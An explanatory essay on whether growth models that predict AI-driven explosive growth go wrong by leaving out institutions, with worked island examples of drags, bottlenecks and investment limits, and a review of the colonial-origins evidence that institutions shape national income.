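# Institutions and other factors that growth models leave out, and what they mean for forecasts of explosive growth

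## How growth models predict explosive growth, and where institutions are missing

Growth models are small sets of equations that economists use to explain why economies grow. One equation relates an economy's yearly output to its machines, workers and technology, and the others describe how those inputs change over time. The standard models fit the past century of growth in rich countries fairly well. When economists change one assumption, so that AI can do the work that people now do, many of these models predict that the world economy will grow about ten times as fast as it does today.

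These models contain no courts, parliaments, customs or planning offices. People in them save, build and invent, and nobody seizes a new factory or refuses it a permit. Many economic historians think the missing institutions determine which societies save, build and invent. If they are right, a forecast that omits these institutions might predict growth that is too early or too fast, or it might still hold, depending on how each institution affects growth.

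The present debate goes back to two reviews. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021), a study for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), concluded that explosive growth this century was plausible but far from certain. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu 2023, revised 2024), a paper from the research group Epoch AI, examined three arguments for explosive growth and nine against. More recently, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues 2026) derived a more general condition for explosive growth, for an economy in which progress in one field of research speeds up the others. In the paper's simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of work elsewhere is enough for output to reach infinity within six years. The older model is simpler and shows the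 mechanism with two equations.

### An island with a hundred machines

Take an island where 100 workers and 100 machines make 100 tonnes of goods a year. Its production function, the rule that turns inputs into output, might be

Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α)

Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, computers) and L is labour. The exponent α measures how strongly output responds to capital; Erdil and Besiroglu use 0.3 for the United States. A is total factor productivity, or TFP, the part of output that measured capital and labour do not explain. On the island, A starts at 1.

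If the islanders double their machines to 200 and keep the same workers, output rises only to 123 tonnes, and at 400 machines it reaches 152. Each new machine adds less than the one before because fewer workers are free to run it. If the number of workers doubles along with the machines, output doubles to 200 tonnes, since the islanders can build a copy of the whole operation next door. If A then doubles as well, output reaches 400 tonnes.

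An input is endogenous when the model's own equations determine how it changes, and exogenous when the modeller supplies its path from outside. Capital is nearly always endogenous. The islanders, for example, set aside a fraction of output, the saving rate s, and turn it into machines. Labour is usually exogenous. Davidson found that most of the models economists use to project world output to 2100 treat technology as exogenous too, typically as a constant yearly improvement. Such a model is little help in predicting a change in the pace of technology, because the modeller chose that pace in advance.

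### What counts as explosive

Explosive growth means that gross world product (GWP), the inflation-adjusted value of everything the world produces in a year, grows by at least 30% a year. The International Monetary Fund expects growth of 3.1% in 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). The world economy would double in about 23 years at 3.1% growth, and in a little over two and a half years at 30%.

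Erdil and Besiroglu add the condition that GWP must exceed 130% of its highest value in any earlier year. Suppose a war cuts GWP from a peak of 100 to 60, and rebuilding then lifts it to 84 in a year. The economy has grown 40%, but the year does not count because GWP has not passed 130. They also require that statistical agencies measure output at least as well as those of today's frontier economies do, so their definition includes the assumption that one institution keeps working.

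### How more output leads to faster growth

Many factories can use the same machine design at once, though each machine can work in only one factory at a time. Economists call ideas non-rival for this reason, and Davidson traces the following argument to a 1990 paper by the economist Paul Romer. The islanders could double output without any new ideas by copying every workshop and every worker, since the second set of workshops can use the same designs. If they also have new ideas in the meantime, output more than doubles, a property called increasing returns.

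Increasing returns speed up growth only if the economy can use its output to expand all the inputs that matter. An input is accumulable if more output leads to more of it. Machines are accumulable, but workers today mostly are not.

They used to be, on Davidson's account. When food was scarce, more output meant that more people survived, more people had more ideas, and the ideas raised output again. World growth went from about 0.03% a year in 5000 BCE to 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. But from about 1880, families in the richest countries had fewer children as incomes rose. Extra output now made people richer without making more of them, the loop broke, and income per person in the leading economies has grown at roughly 2% a year since. (Most papers on very long-run growth put the weight elsewhere, as Davidson concedes, on a one-time change around the Industrial Revolution.)

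An AI system that can do a worker's job is a machine, so the economy can use its output to make more of them, and labour can accumulate again. Trammell and Korinek explain why this matters so much in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised 2025), a survey of such models. At present capital and labour complement each other, and the scarcer of the two limits output. Capital accumulates as the economy grows but labour does not, so lasting growth depends on technology that makes each worker more productive. If machines can fully replace workers, labour no longer limits output. In the extreme case, A is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year.

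### The condition for accelerating growth

Erdil and Besiroglu compress the argument into two equations. With AI doing all the work, L drops out of the production function and K now includes the AI workers:

Y = A · K^β

(dA/dt)/A ∝ A^(−φ) · I^λ

The left side of the second equation is the growth rate of technology. I is the amount the economy invests in research. The exponent λ describes how far extra research effort speeds up discovery, and φ how much harder ideas get to find as technology advances. The two equations together produce accelerating growth if

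λ/φ + β > 1

For technology to grow at a steady rate, the right side of the second equation has to stay constant, so A^φ must rise in proportion to I^λ. This makes A proportional to I^(λ/φ). Erdil and Besiroglu take λ/φ from Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who estimated it at about 0.32 for the United States. Research spending therefore has to double for TFP to eventually rise by a factor of 2^0.32, or about 25%, which is the sense in which ideas are getting harder to find.

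Now suppose the islanders double both their machines and their research. Doubling the machines multiplies output by 2^β, and doubling the research multiplies it by 2^0.32. If output more than doubles, output per machine rises. Because the islanders save a fixed share of output, their stock of machines then grows faster, and the next doubling takes less time. If output less than doubles, each doubling takes longer than the last.

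| β | Situation on the island | Output after machines and research both double |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Machines need human workers, whose number does not change | × 1.54 |
| 0.68 | AI does all the work, but other scarce inputs hold output back severely | × 2.00 |
| 0.95 | AI does all the work and land earns 5% of income | × 2.41 |
| 1 | AI does all the work and nothing else is scarce | × 2.50 |

The first row roughly describes the present and shows why growth is not accelerating now. The border lies at 1 − 0.32 = 0.68. The copying argument suggests that β should be 1 if every physical input can be accumulated. Trammell and Korinek put the share of natural resources in income below 5%, which would lower β only to about 0.95, still well above the border.

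*The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), an essay on both reviews published by the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, objects that the forecast rests on a knife edge, because capital stops driving growth by itself as soon as its exponent falls even slightly below 1. This is true of a model without research. When research responds to output, however, the knife edge is steady growth, which requires the exponents to add up to exactly 1, and growth is explosive whenever they add up to more. The essay's other objection, that λ/φ would drift from 0.32 toward zero as AI researchers multiplied, seems more serious, because nobody has measured the returns to research in an economy with a billion automated researchers. Still, at β = 0.95 the exponents add up to more than 1 until λ/φ falls to 0.05.

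The condition guarantees that growth speeds up, but it doesn't determine when growth passes 30%. Taken literally, it also implies that output becomes infinite at a finite date, which nobody believes. Davidson answers that a model can be informative within a range and fail outside it.

Erdil and Besiroglu describe a second route to 30% growth, in which technology stays fixed and the economy grows just by building AI workers. From the price of computer hardware and an estimate of the computation a human brain performs, they estimate that one AI worker would cost about $15,000. Growth then reaches 30% a year if the economy saves a fifth of its output. This is a rough figure, and with the high-end estimate of the brain's computation, they find explosive growth unlikely at the hardware prices of the time.

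### Institutions, and the causes behind the causes

The growth models described so far leave out institutions. The standard definition comes from the economic historian Douglass North, whose *Institutions* (1991) defines them as the constraints that people devise to structure their dealings with one another. They include constitutions and property rights, as well as taboos, customs and codes of conduct. North's Nobel lecture, *Economic Performance through Time* (1993), also includes the way a society enforces its rules, so a rule against theft that no one enforces is a different institution from the same rule with a police force.

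North distinguishes institutions from organisations. Institutions are the rules of the game, and organisations such as firms, political parties, unions and universities are the players. The rules determine which organisations form. For example, North says that where piracy is profitable, people will form organisations to engage in it.

*Institutions as a Fundamental Cause of Long-Run Growth* (Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson, 2005) separates proximate causes of growth from fundamental ones. The proximate causes are capital, skills and technology. The fundamental causes are whatever leads one society to accumulate these and another not to, and the paper considers institutions, geography and culture as candidates. It quotes North and Thomas (1973), who wrote that innovation, education and capital accumulation "are not causes of growth; they *are* growth". On this view, saying that a country became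 rich because it built factories comes close to restating the fact that it became rich.

Classic growth models assume that every economy has the same good institutions. As Acemoglu and colleagues point out, people in these models have secure property and trade in working markets. When one economy grows faster than another, the explanation therefore has to be something else, such as thrift. Even in Romer's model, where growth comes from research, a country does more research because its people are more patient or because ideas come more easily, not because its courts uphold patents.

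### Where the equations hold institutions still

Suppose theft is now common on the island, so half the workers spend their days guarding machines. A statistician counts all 100 workers and 100 machines, finds only 62 tonnes of output, and records a TFP of 0.62. The island's measured "technology" has fallen by more than a third, although the islanders know everything they knew before.

Economists calculate A, the productivity term in growth models, as a residual. They divide output by what the measured inputs should have produced, so A includes the effects of everything they failed to measure. *Why Do Some Countries Produce So Much More Output per Worker than Others?* (Hall and Jones, 1999) compared output per worker across countries and traced the differences to institutions and government policies, which it calls social infrastructure. An American worker produced 35 times as much as a worker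 in Niger. Hall and Jones attribute a factor of 1.5 to capital and 3.1 to education, which leaves a residual factor of 7.7. This calculation alone can't separate the contribution of technology from that of law, organisation or measurement error. But firms in Niger can in principle use designs that already exist elsewhere, so a gap that large is hard to attribute to missing ideas alone.

The second equation is a problem for the forecast because it makes the whole residual, A, grow with research spending. If part of A consists of reliable courts and honest officials, doubling the number of AI researchers may not improve that part by 25%, or at all. Bloom and colleagues estimated their 0.32 from data on the United States, whose basic legal order stayed in place throughout, so we can infer little from it about what research achieves when the rest of A is poor or getting worse.

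Institutions also affect the saving rate, because people save and invest when they expect to keep the proceeds. In their proof, Erdil and Besiroglu assume that constant shares of output go to research and to new machines. In their calculation with AI workers, growth is proportional to the saving rate, so saving a fifth of output gives growth of 30% a year, a tenth gives 15%, and a twentieth gives less than 8%. Trammell and Korinek argue that saving could not fall fast enough to stop the acceleration, because returns to capital would become so high that even impatient investors would hold on to their machines. This is a good argument about patience, but it assumes that investors receive the return, and an investor who expects a ruler or a rival to take the machines has less reason to hold on to them. Erdil and Besiroglu come close to this point in an appendix, where they set aside the question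 of whether people would choose the right pattern of saving "in the absence of severe market failures".

Institutions also affect research. The ∝ in the second equation omits a constant, the number of useful ideas that a given amount of effort yields, and the equation assumes that all research aims to raise output. North gives examples of societies that rewarded other goals. Medieval Europe rewarded military technology, and Rome from Constantine onward rewarded the refinement of religious doctrine. When a government offered a large prize for a clock that could fix longitude at sea, people worked on clocks. Research also depends on tolerance, because researchers can be persecuted for their findings, as Galileo was. AI systems that do research might be indifferent to persecution, but somebody still decides what they work on and whether anyone may use the results.

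Finally, the equations keep all of these quantities constant while output multiplies. This assumption did little harm over the past century in the frontier economies, where the basic rules and the growth rate both changed slowly. It is much stronger when the economy doubles every two and a half years. The Foundation for American Innovation doubts that present institutions could survive even a fraction of that pace. Erdil and Besiroglu grant that theories which treat institutions as more fundamental deserve some weight, and that this should lower confidence that a larger labour force is enough for explosive growth. They still find the basic picture persuasive without a more specific critique. It is fair to ask for one, because a constant that is set too high only delays the acceleration, while a missing input that cannot keep up with the others may prevent it.

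Growth could also change the rules. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that wealth brings political power and that those who hold power choose the economic rules, so a large shift in who owns what tends to change institutions, for better or worse. Trammell and Korinek show that labour's share of income falls toward zero when machines replace workers completely. In the equations that yield explosive growth, nearly all income therefore goes to the owners of machines, but every law on property, tax and employment stays the same.

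## How a missing factor changes a model's forecast

Suppose the island sets up a licensing office, and nobody may install a new machine without its approval. People who agree that the office matters for growth could still disagree about the forecast, because the office could affect growth in different ways. If its fees took half of what the islanders set aside for machines, they would postpone explosive growth. If its inspectors had to check everything the island makes and no more could be trained, the shortage of inspectors might or might not prevent explosive growth. If a rule limited how many machines the office could approve in a year, the limit could hold growth at a steady rate well below 30%.

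The illustrative calculations below combine published equations with round numbers for an imaginary office. They use instantaneous growth rates, which compound to slightly more over a year.

### A constant drag

When the accumulable inputs have increasing returns, Erdil and Besiroglu show that output follows an equation of the form

dY/dt = a · Y^c, with c > 1

The constant a collects everything that scales the pace of growth up or down, such as the saving rate and the share of investment that goes on fees. Dividing by Y gives the growth rate, a · Y^(c−1), which rises as output rises. Dividing by Y^c instead and integrating gives output at any later date t, starting from Y0:

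Y^(1−c) = Y0^(1−c) − a(c−1)t

Because 1−c is negative, output becomes infinite when the right side reaches zero, which happens at

t* = Y0^(1−c) / (a(c−1))

Halving a doubles t*. However small a is, t* stays finite as long as a is above zero.

With β = 1, λ = 1 and λ/φ = 0.32, the equations give a c of about 1.24, rounded here to 1.25. If the island grows at 10% a year just after AI takes over all the work, output becomes infinite after 40 years. If the office's fees halve a, growth starts at 5% and output becomes infinite after 80 years. The wait for 30% growth more than doubles, from 27 years to 67.

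With the fees, the island's output also has to rise about 1,300-fold before growth reaches 30%, compared with 81-fold without them. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that people have built on about 1.5% of the world's habitable land, which leaves room for a roughly hundredfold expansion if nobody learns to use land better. So a fee that cannot stop the acceleration by itself could still mean that the economy runs short of land before its growth becomes explosive.

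A drag also does more harm when c is exactly 1, as it is when technology stands still and the economy grows only by building AI workers. Growth then equals a, so halving a permanently cuts growth from 30% to 15%.

### An input that does not grow

Now drop the fees and suppose that production needs inspection. Write Q for the amount of inspection and γ for how strongly output responds to it:

Y = A · K^(1−γ) · Q^γ

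If Q never changes, machines have the exponent β = 1 − γ. The condition for accelerating growth, λ/φ + β > 1, becomes 0.32 + 1 − γ > 1, which holds only if γ is below 0.32. This means growth still accelerates if losing a tenth of the inspectors would reduce the island's output by less than about 3.3%.

A fixed input affects growth even if research does not respond to output. In Trammell and Korinek's version, technology improves at a constant rate and growth settles at that rate divided by γ. If technology improves by 1% a year, growth is 20% a year when γ is 0.05 and about 3% when γ is 0.32.

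Economists can estimate γ for land from the share of income that landowners collect as rent, which indicates how much output depends on land. They have no comparable figure for honest inspection or public trust, because nobody collects rent on them.

Nor does Q have to stay fixed. Suppose Q rises by q percent whenever output rises by 1%. The same reasoning then gives the condition

γ · (1 − q) < 0.32

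If the office can expand in step with output, q is 1 and inspection never stops the acceleration. If it expands half as fast, the limit on γ is 0.64. But q may also be negative. If inspection shrinks by 0.5% for every 1% of growth, the limit falls to 0.21. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a decline of this kind. Somebody has to verify that AI systems did what people intended, which takes human attention and institutional capacity. The paper argues that the way firms adopt AI is destroying the apprenticeships in which future verifiers would learn the work.

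### When machines cannot make up for the shortage

In the formula with γ, enough machines can make up for any shortage of inspectors. Doubling the machines raises output by the same percentage whether there are ten inspectors per machine or one inspector per thousand machines. This seems to overstate how well machines can make up for a shortage of an input like court rulings.

Economists use a CES function, short for constant elasticity of substitution, when they want to choose how well inputs replace one another. For an economy with many tasks it is

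Y = A · (average of x^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ)

where x is the amount of input that goes into a task. The elasticity of substitution, σ, equals 1/(1−ρ). It measures how far users switch away from an input when its relative price rises. At σ = 0.5, a 10% rise in the relative price of one input leads users to cut their relative use of it by about 5%. At σ = 1 the function turns into the type with fixed exponents used above. As σ approaches zero, the tasks become like left and right shoes, and extra units of one are useless without the other.

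With ρ = −1, which is σ = 0.5, output is proportional to one divided by the average of 1/x. The island's 100 workers are split evenly among ten equally important tasks and produce 100 tonnes. Machines then become able to do nine of the tasks in unlimited quantities, but inspection still needs people. For those nine tasks 1/x falls to zero, so the average of 1/x falls to a tenth of its earlier value and output rises tenfold, to 1,000 tonnes. If the 90 displaced workers then become inspectors, there are ten times as many people inspecting, and output rises tenfold again, to 10,000 tonnes.

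In general, if a fraction f of the tasks stays with people, output rises by a factor of f^(1/ρ) when no workers can move from the automated tasks to the remaining ones, and f^((1−ρ)/ρ) when all of them can. Erdil and Besiroglu give the larger figure, 100-fold, for f = 10% and ρ = −1. Their calculation is correct if the freed resources are useful in the remaining tasks. Former bookkeepers could retrain as inspectors, and perhaps as judges if the government opens more courts. It is much harder to see how 90 idle workers could produce ten times as much public trust, so the tenfold gain from the first formula is the better illustration for an institution like that.

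| σ | ρ | Gain if freed resources can move | Gain if they cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | −0.43 | × 2,150 | × 215 |
| 0.5 | −1 | × 100 | × 10 |
| 0.33 | −2 | × 32 | × 3.2 |
| 0.3 | −2.33 | × 27 | × 2.7 |

The table keeps f at 10%. Its figures are level effects, or one-time rises in output, so whether growth becomes explosive depends on how quickly those rises happen. Growth is at least 30% a year if a hundredfold gain takes less than about 17 years, a tenfold gain less than nine, or a 2.7-fold gain less than four.

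Economists disagree about which row is right. Erdil and Besiroglu rely on estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 for the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour in the United States, and they think values of ρ below −2 are probably outside the plausible range. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, set σ at 0.3, which is just outside that range. They point out that when wages rise, firms hand more tasks to machines, so capital and labour replace each other more easily than tasks do. The measured elasticity is therefore an upper bound on σ.

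They also note that the share of American business income that pays for computers has fallen from around 4.3% at the end of the 1990s to 3.0%, even though a computer chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computers could easily replace other inputs, their share should have risen as they became abundant.

With σ at 0.3, Jones and Tonetti calculate that if machines did all cognitive work, about a third of the economy, infinitely well, output would rise by less than a fifth. They assume here that none of the freed resources move into the remaining tasks. If those resources could move as freely as in the island example, the gain would be nearly 80%.

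Long-run growth depends on whether people keep any tasks permanently. In Jones and Tonetti's simulation, if 3% of tasks are reserved for people, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which they assume people improve at those tasks. If machines eventually take over every task in the simulation, growth explodes, and income becomes infinite around 2060 when the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has. Jones (2026) concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth accelerates only after machines have taken over the vast majority of these "weak links".

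Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that research in this model improves every task at once, whereas real inventors would concentrate on the bottlenecks, where the rewards are greatest. Coey also doubts that parameters fitted to the past 40 years will hold once AI changes how people do research. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough.

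These replies are good when the bottleneck is technical, like a robot's grip, but weaker when a law creates it. If the island's law requires human inspection, a better inspection machine won't ease the bottleneck until somebody changes the law.

### A limit on the speed of adjustment

Suppose instead that inspection is no problem, but the office may approve only one new machine a year for every ten already running. The stock of machines then grows by at most 10% a year, however much the islanders save.

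With β = 1 output is A · K, so its growth rate g is the growth rate of A plus 10%. In the long run A grows 0.32 times as fast as research spending, and research spending grows as fast as output. Therefore

g = 0.32 · g + 0.10, which gives g = 0.10/0.68 = 14.7%

Growth settles near 14.7%. The islanders have more savings than they can turn into machines, and they consume the rest. If the limit also applies to the machines that do research, technology grows by only 3.2% a year and output by 13.2%. Limiting the island to a fixed number of new machines a year would slow growth even more. Adding ten machines a year is 10% growth on an island with 100 machines but only 5% once it has 200, so growth would fall toward zero.

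For output to grow 30% a year, the island's stock of machines would have to grow 20.4% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu cite China as a precedent, since it grew around 10% a year over long periods and around 15% at its fastest. If the island's stock of machines grew 15% a year, its output would grow 22%. They find it plausible that an economy that had AI to help it build could grow faster than China did. Samuel Hammond, who wrote the Foundation for American Innovation's essay, replies that China was growing from a much lower base. China was also catching up with richer countries, so its record is weak evidence about how fast a frontier economy could build.

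A delay in investment slows growth but, unlike a speed limit on investment, does not set a maximum growth rate. Erdil and Besiroglu model a delay in which savings turn into working machines only gradually. If the average lag is a little over three years, an economy that would have grown at 30% grows at 18.5%. They regard a reduction of this size as small compared with the other uncertainties, although here it takes the economy below the threshold for explosive growth. With the same lag, an economy that would have grown at 300% grows at 81%, so the delay removes a larger share of growth as the economy speeds up.

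### Do the forecasts rest on a knife edge?

Hammond argues that explosive growth follows trivially from the models' assumptions and that, for example, a slightly lower exponent on capital would undo the forecast. Hammond would therefore treat such models as thought experiments.

Erdil and Besiroglu can point to the wide margin between β = 1 and the threshold of 0.68. The forecast also doesn't depend on one model, since explosive growth can appear in models without increasing returns, with technology improving at a fixed rate, or with investment delays. Erdil and Besiroglu ran their bottleneck calculation with 25% of tasks left to people and σ = 1/3, values they consider pessimistic, and still found an eightfold rise in output.

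This answers the claim that a tiny change in β would reverse the forecast, but it defends the figure of 30% less well. With λ = 1, lowering β from 1 to 0.8 lowers c from about 1.24 to 1.11. Growth still accelerates, but output must rise more than 20,000-fold before growth triples from 10% to 30%, compared with less than a hundredfold at β = 1. An economy on one planet might never grow that much. Explosive growth would then depend on AI workers being cheap enough for growth to start near 30%. The eightfold gain also assumes that freed resources can move to the remaining tasks. If they cannot, output only doubles. When discussing AI systems that need human supervision, Erdil and Besiroglu concede that these values could plausibly block explosive growth.

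Hammond also doubts that increasing returns in one business add up to increasing returns for the whole economy. A pizzeria may earn more, invest more and get better at making pizza, but eventually its customers want hamburgers, and ideas about pizza don't necessarily help make those. In growth theories of this kind, research spreads over more and more products as the economy expands. The value of λ/φ for the whole economy would then be lower than studies of single industries suggest, perhaps close to zero.

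Other researchers expect it to be higher. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate of about 0.6 by Ekerdt and Wu, who correct for the falling average ability of researchers as their numbers grew. AI would avoid that problem, since laboratories could copy their best system. For AI research alone, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. These describe progress in AI itself, and an economy might turn better AI into more output much less readily. Both thresholds are sensitive to this number:

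| λ/φ | A fixed input stops the acceleration if γ is at least | Growth if capital can grow by only 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | any value above 0 | 10% |
| 0.32 | 0.32 | 14.7% |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 25% |
| 1.2 | no value | keeps accelerating |

Hammond thinks productivity rises by roughly equal steps instead of equal percentages, and that AI will make the steps larger for a time. Equal steps alone would not keep growth from accelerating. If machines can do everything and β is 1, the growth rate is the saving rate times A, so it rises with every step in A. But if the equation includes a fixed input, equal steps become ever smaller percentages, and growth fades. Hammond's forecast therefore requires something essential to stay scarce, and Hammond suggests human demand and present institutions as candidates.

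Erdil and Besiroglu estimate how often such obstacles appear. After the agricultural era, growth rates rose about thirtyfold before one new bottleneck, slow population growth, stopped the acceleration. From this, a standard rule for estimating the probability of rare events gives a 40% chance that another bottleneck appears before growth speeds up tenfold. After looking at land, energy and physical capital, they lower this to between 10% and 33%. One past bottleneck is very little evidence for such an estimate, and they did not look at courts or public trust.

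### What would have to be measured

The economist Ben Golub found similar gaps when reviewing GATE, Epoch AI's model linking AI investment to economic growth. He wanted the model to include taxes and subsidies, which can act as a constant drag. He also called some of the assumptions about adjustment costs controversial and warned that the results might be fragile because ρ stays fixed while AI improves.

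If a factor is suspected of slowing growth, researchers should measure whether the share of resources it takes stays constant as the economy grows. An office that takes half of every investment on an island with 100 machines, and still takes half when there are 10,000, only scales down *a*. If the share rises, something the office needs is running short.

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) takes its test for a shortage from the economist Pascual Restrepo. A task is a bottleneck if unlimited growth in output requires unlimited growth in either the amount of the task or the value of a little more of it. The work of institutions rarely has a market price, but researchers could estimate what firms would pay to get a ruling or a permit a month earlier. If the total value of an institution's work stays at a constant share of output, the formula with γ fits and the share is an estimate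 of γ. If the share keeps rising as everything else becomes abundant, σ is below 1 and the CES calculation is the right one.

Researchers would also need to know whether the institution grows with output, and whether ten times the staff would do ten times the work. Both might be true of a land registry. The second is probably not true of a supreme court that has to settle the law for everyone, because more judges would not necessarily settle it faster.

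A limit on how fast the stock of machines can grow is visible only when people are trying hard to exceed it. If returns on new machines double and the stock still grows no faster after several years, there is a ceiling, whereas a late but full response shows only a lag. This test is seldom possible in an economy growing at 3% a year.

An estimate made in ordinary times can also miss a later shortage. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) warns that a feedback loop may weaken as a critical input, such as human judgement in research, becomes scarce, so an estimate of the loop's strength made while that input is plentiful could be too high later. The licensing office might have little effect while the island adds five machines a year, but limit how many it can add when it tries to add fifty.

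## The evidence that institutions make countries richer or poorer

The richest fifth of the world's countries are about 30 times as rich as the poorest fifth, and the poorest are not catching up, according to *They provided an explanation for why some countries are rich* (2024), a background paper from the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences. The Academy published the paper when it awarded that year's economics prize to Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson, who attribute much of the gap to institutions. The imaginary licensing office's fees only halved the pace of growth, but if institutions cause even part of a thirtyfold gap, a forecast that ignores them could be wrong by much more than a factor of two.

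### From political power to income

The theory starts with the rules on property and markets, which determine how much people gain from investing, studying and adopting new techniques. Acemoglu and colleagues call these rules economic institutions, and count them as good if they protect the property of a broad cross-section of society and give people fairly equal access to resources. This definition avoids a circular argument in which good institutions are whatever produces growth.

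The group with the most political power usually gets the rules it prefers. Some of this power is de jure, which a constitution grants, for example to a king or a parliament. Some is de facto, and comes from being able to hire soldiers, organise a revolt or buy influence. People the rules have made rich can pay to defend them, so bad institutions can last for centuries, until something like a new technology or trade route enriches a different group.

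Nobody has reason to believe a king who promises to respect property, because he can still seize it later, even though a richer country would pay him more tax. Medieval kings often defaulted on their debts. In seventeenth-century England, merchants and landowners who had grown rich from land and Atlantic trade could field armies strong enough to defeat the Stuart kings. They then limited the crown's powers permanently, because their own military advantage might not last.

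### Korea after 1945

The division of Korea comes close to a controlled experiment. Before it, the two halves had the same language and culture and a similar climate. Income per person was about the same in both, and the north had more of the heavy industry built under Japanese occupation. The North then abolished private property in land and capital. The South kept it and relied more on markets, especially after Park Chung Hee took power in 1961. Acemoglu and colleagues report that by 2000 income per person was $16,100 in the South and $1,000 in the North. Income per person has to grow an average of more than five percentage points a year faster in one country than in the other to open a sixteenfold gap in 50 years.

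They concede that Korea is a single, extreme case. Few people doubt that decades of central planning make a country poorer, but we can learn little from this about differences among market economies. Korea is also a better test of economic institutions than of political ones, because South Korea was under authoritarian rule for most of its fast growth and became a democracy only in 1987.

### Settler mortality as a natural experiment

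Countries with secure property rights tend to be richer, but this does not show that one causes the other. Rich countries can afford better courts. A hot climate might cause both poverty and bad government. The experts who rate institutions might also give higher marks to countries they know to be rich.

Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2001), in *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development*, therefore looked for an instrument, a variable that had influenced institutions in the past but had no other effect on income today. They chose the death rate that Europeans faced in the colonies. Where Europeans could survive, as in New Zealand, many settled and demanded the property rights and elected assemblies they knew from home. Where malaria and yellow fever killed them, the colonial powers set up states to extract minerals, crops and forced labour, and local elites often kept these states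 running after independence. Most local adults had acquired immunity to the two diseases in childhood, so the paper argues that the diseases themselves would not have kept these countries poor.

The sample is 64 former colonies. The measure of institutions is a private firm's rating, from 0 to 10, of how safe investments are from seizure by the government, averaged over 1985 to 1995. The paper's coefficients imply that where settlers' death rate was twice as high, the rating is about 0.42 points lower and income per person is about a third lower. If the death rate affects income only through institutions, the 0.42-point difference accounts for the whole income difference, which means that one full point on the rating multiplies income by about 2.6.

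The paper's coefficient for this effect on the logarithm of income is 0.94, with a standard error of 0.16. On this estimate, Nigeria's income could rise as much as sevenfold in the long run if its institutions became as good as Chile's. Chile was about 11 times as rich as Nigeria. The working-paper version, Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2000), concluded that institutions explain about three-quarters of the income differences across former colonies.

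The simple correlation gives a coefficient of only 0.52, or a factor of 1.7 per point. Surprisingly, the estimate rises when the method removes the influence of income on institutions. Acemoglu and colleagues attribute this to the crude rating, which captures only part of the institutions that matter, so a simple comparison understates the effect of institutions. The estimate would be too high if settler mortality had reduced income in some other way. They tested for this by controlling for climate, religion, the colonising country and present-day malaria, and the result changed little. Leaving out Africa changes it more than they suggest, lowering the coefficient to 0.58, or a factor of 1.8 per point, but it remains well above zero.

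Acemoglu and colleagues also answer the geographical explanation with what they call the reversal of fortune. In 1500 the lands of the Aztecs, the Incas and the Mughals were more urban, and probably richer, than the areas that became the United States, Canada and Australia. The order is now reversed, although the geography has stayed the same. They found no such reversal among countries that Europeans did not colonise.

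### The dispute over the death rates

The calculation is only as reliable as its mortality figures, which Albouy (2012) reviewed country by country in a comment also titled *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development*. Only 28 of the 64 countries have a rate from within their own borders, and the original study assigned the other 36 a rate from elsewhere. For example, it used figures from three French campaigns in western Mali for Mali, Niger and five other countries, including Angola and Uganda.

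The death rates for 16 Latin American countries come from deaths among bishops, between four and ten in each of three temperature zones. The study multiplied these rates by 4.25 to match the losses of French soldiers in Mexico. Hong Kong's low rate of 14.9 deaths per thousand comes from British troops fighting near Beijing. British soldiers stationed in Hong Kong in the 1840s died at a rate of 285 per thousand.

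Albouy also objects that some rates come from soldiers in barracks and others from soldiers on campaign, who caught more diseases because they lacked clean water and shelter. The study used campaign rates more often for poor countries with insecure property, which favours its hypothesis. When Albouy controls for this and drops the 36 borrowed rates, the link between mortality and institutions nearly disappears. The method then fails, because it divides the effect of mortality on income by the effect of mortality on institutions. If the effect on institutions might be zero, the result could be almost any number, and many of Albouy's confidence intervals are infinitely wide.

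Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2011), in *Hither Thou Shalt Come, But No Further*, replied that Albouy had discarded almost 60% of the sample, including countries with good historical evidence, and had coded campaigns inconsistently. They agreed that some of the highest mortality rates were unreliable, so they capped all rates at 250 per thousand, which a leading nineteenth-century expert had considered the maximum for Europeans in the unhealthiest places. With the cap, the link holds even in the 28 countries whose figures nobody disputes. It also holds there without the cap if they exclude Gambia, whose institutions had received an unusually favourable rating.

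The cap works well for the errors in Mali, where it reduces the three rates of 2,940, 400 and 280 to 250. It doesn't correct the rates for bishops, which were already below 250 after adjustment. The result for the 28 countries makes it less likely that bad data created the whole relationship. But the size of the relationship is very uncertain, because it can appear or disappear depending on one small country. The study therefore supports the figure of 0.94 much less well than it supports the claim that insecure property makes countries poorer.

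### Institutions or skills?

In *Do Institutions Cause Growth?* (2004), Glaeser, La Porta and colleagues agree that European settlers mattered but argue that the settlers contributed mainly their education and skills. If so, colonies with educated settlers could have prospered first and improved their institutions later.

Acemoglu, Gallego and Robinson (2014), in *Institutions, Human Capital and Development*, reply that the history of the Americas does not fit this account. Europeans seem to have brought more education per person to extractive colonies such as Mexico and Peru than to the future United States. The United States overtook them in education later, because its institutions supported schooling for most of the population.

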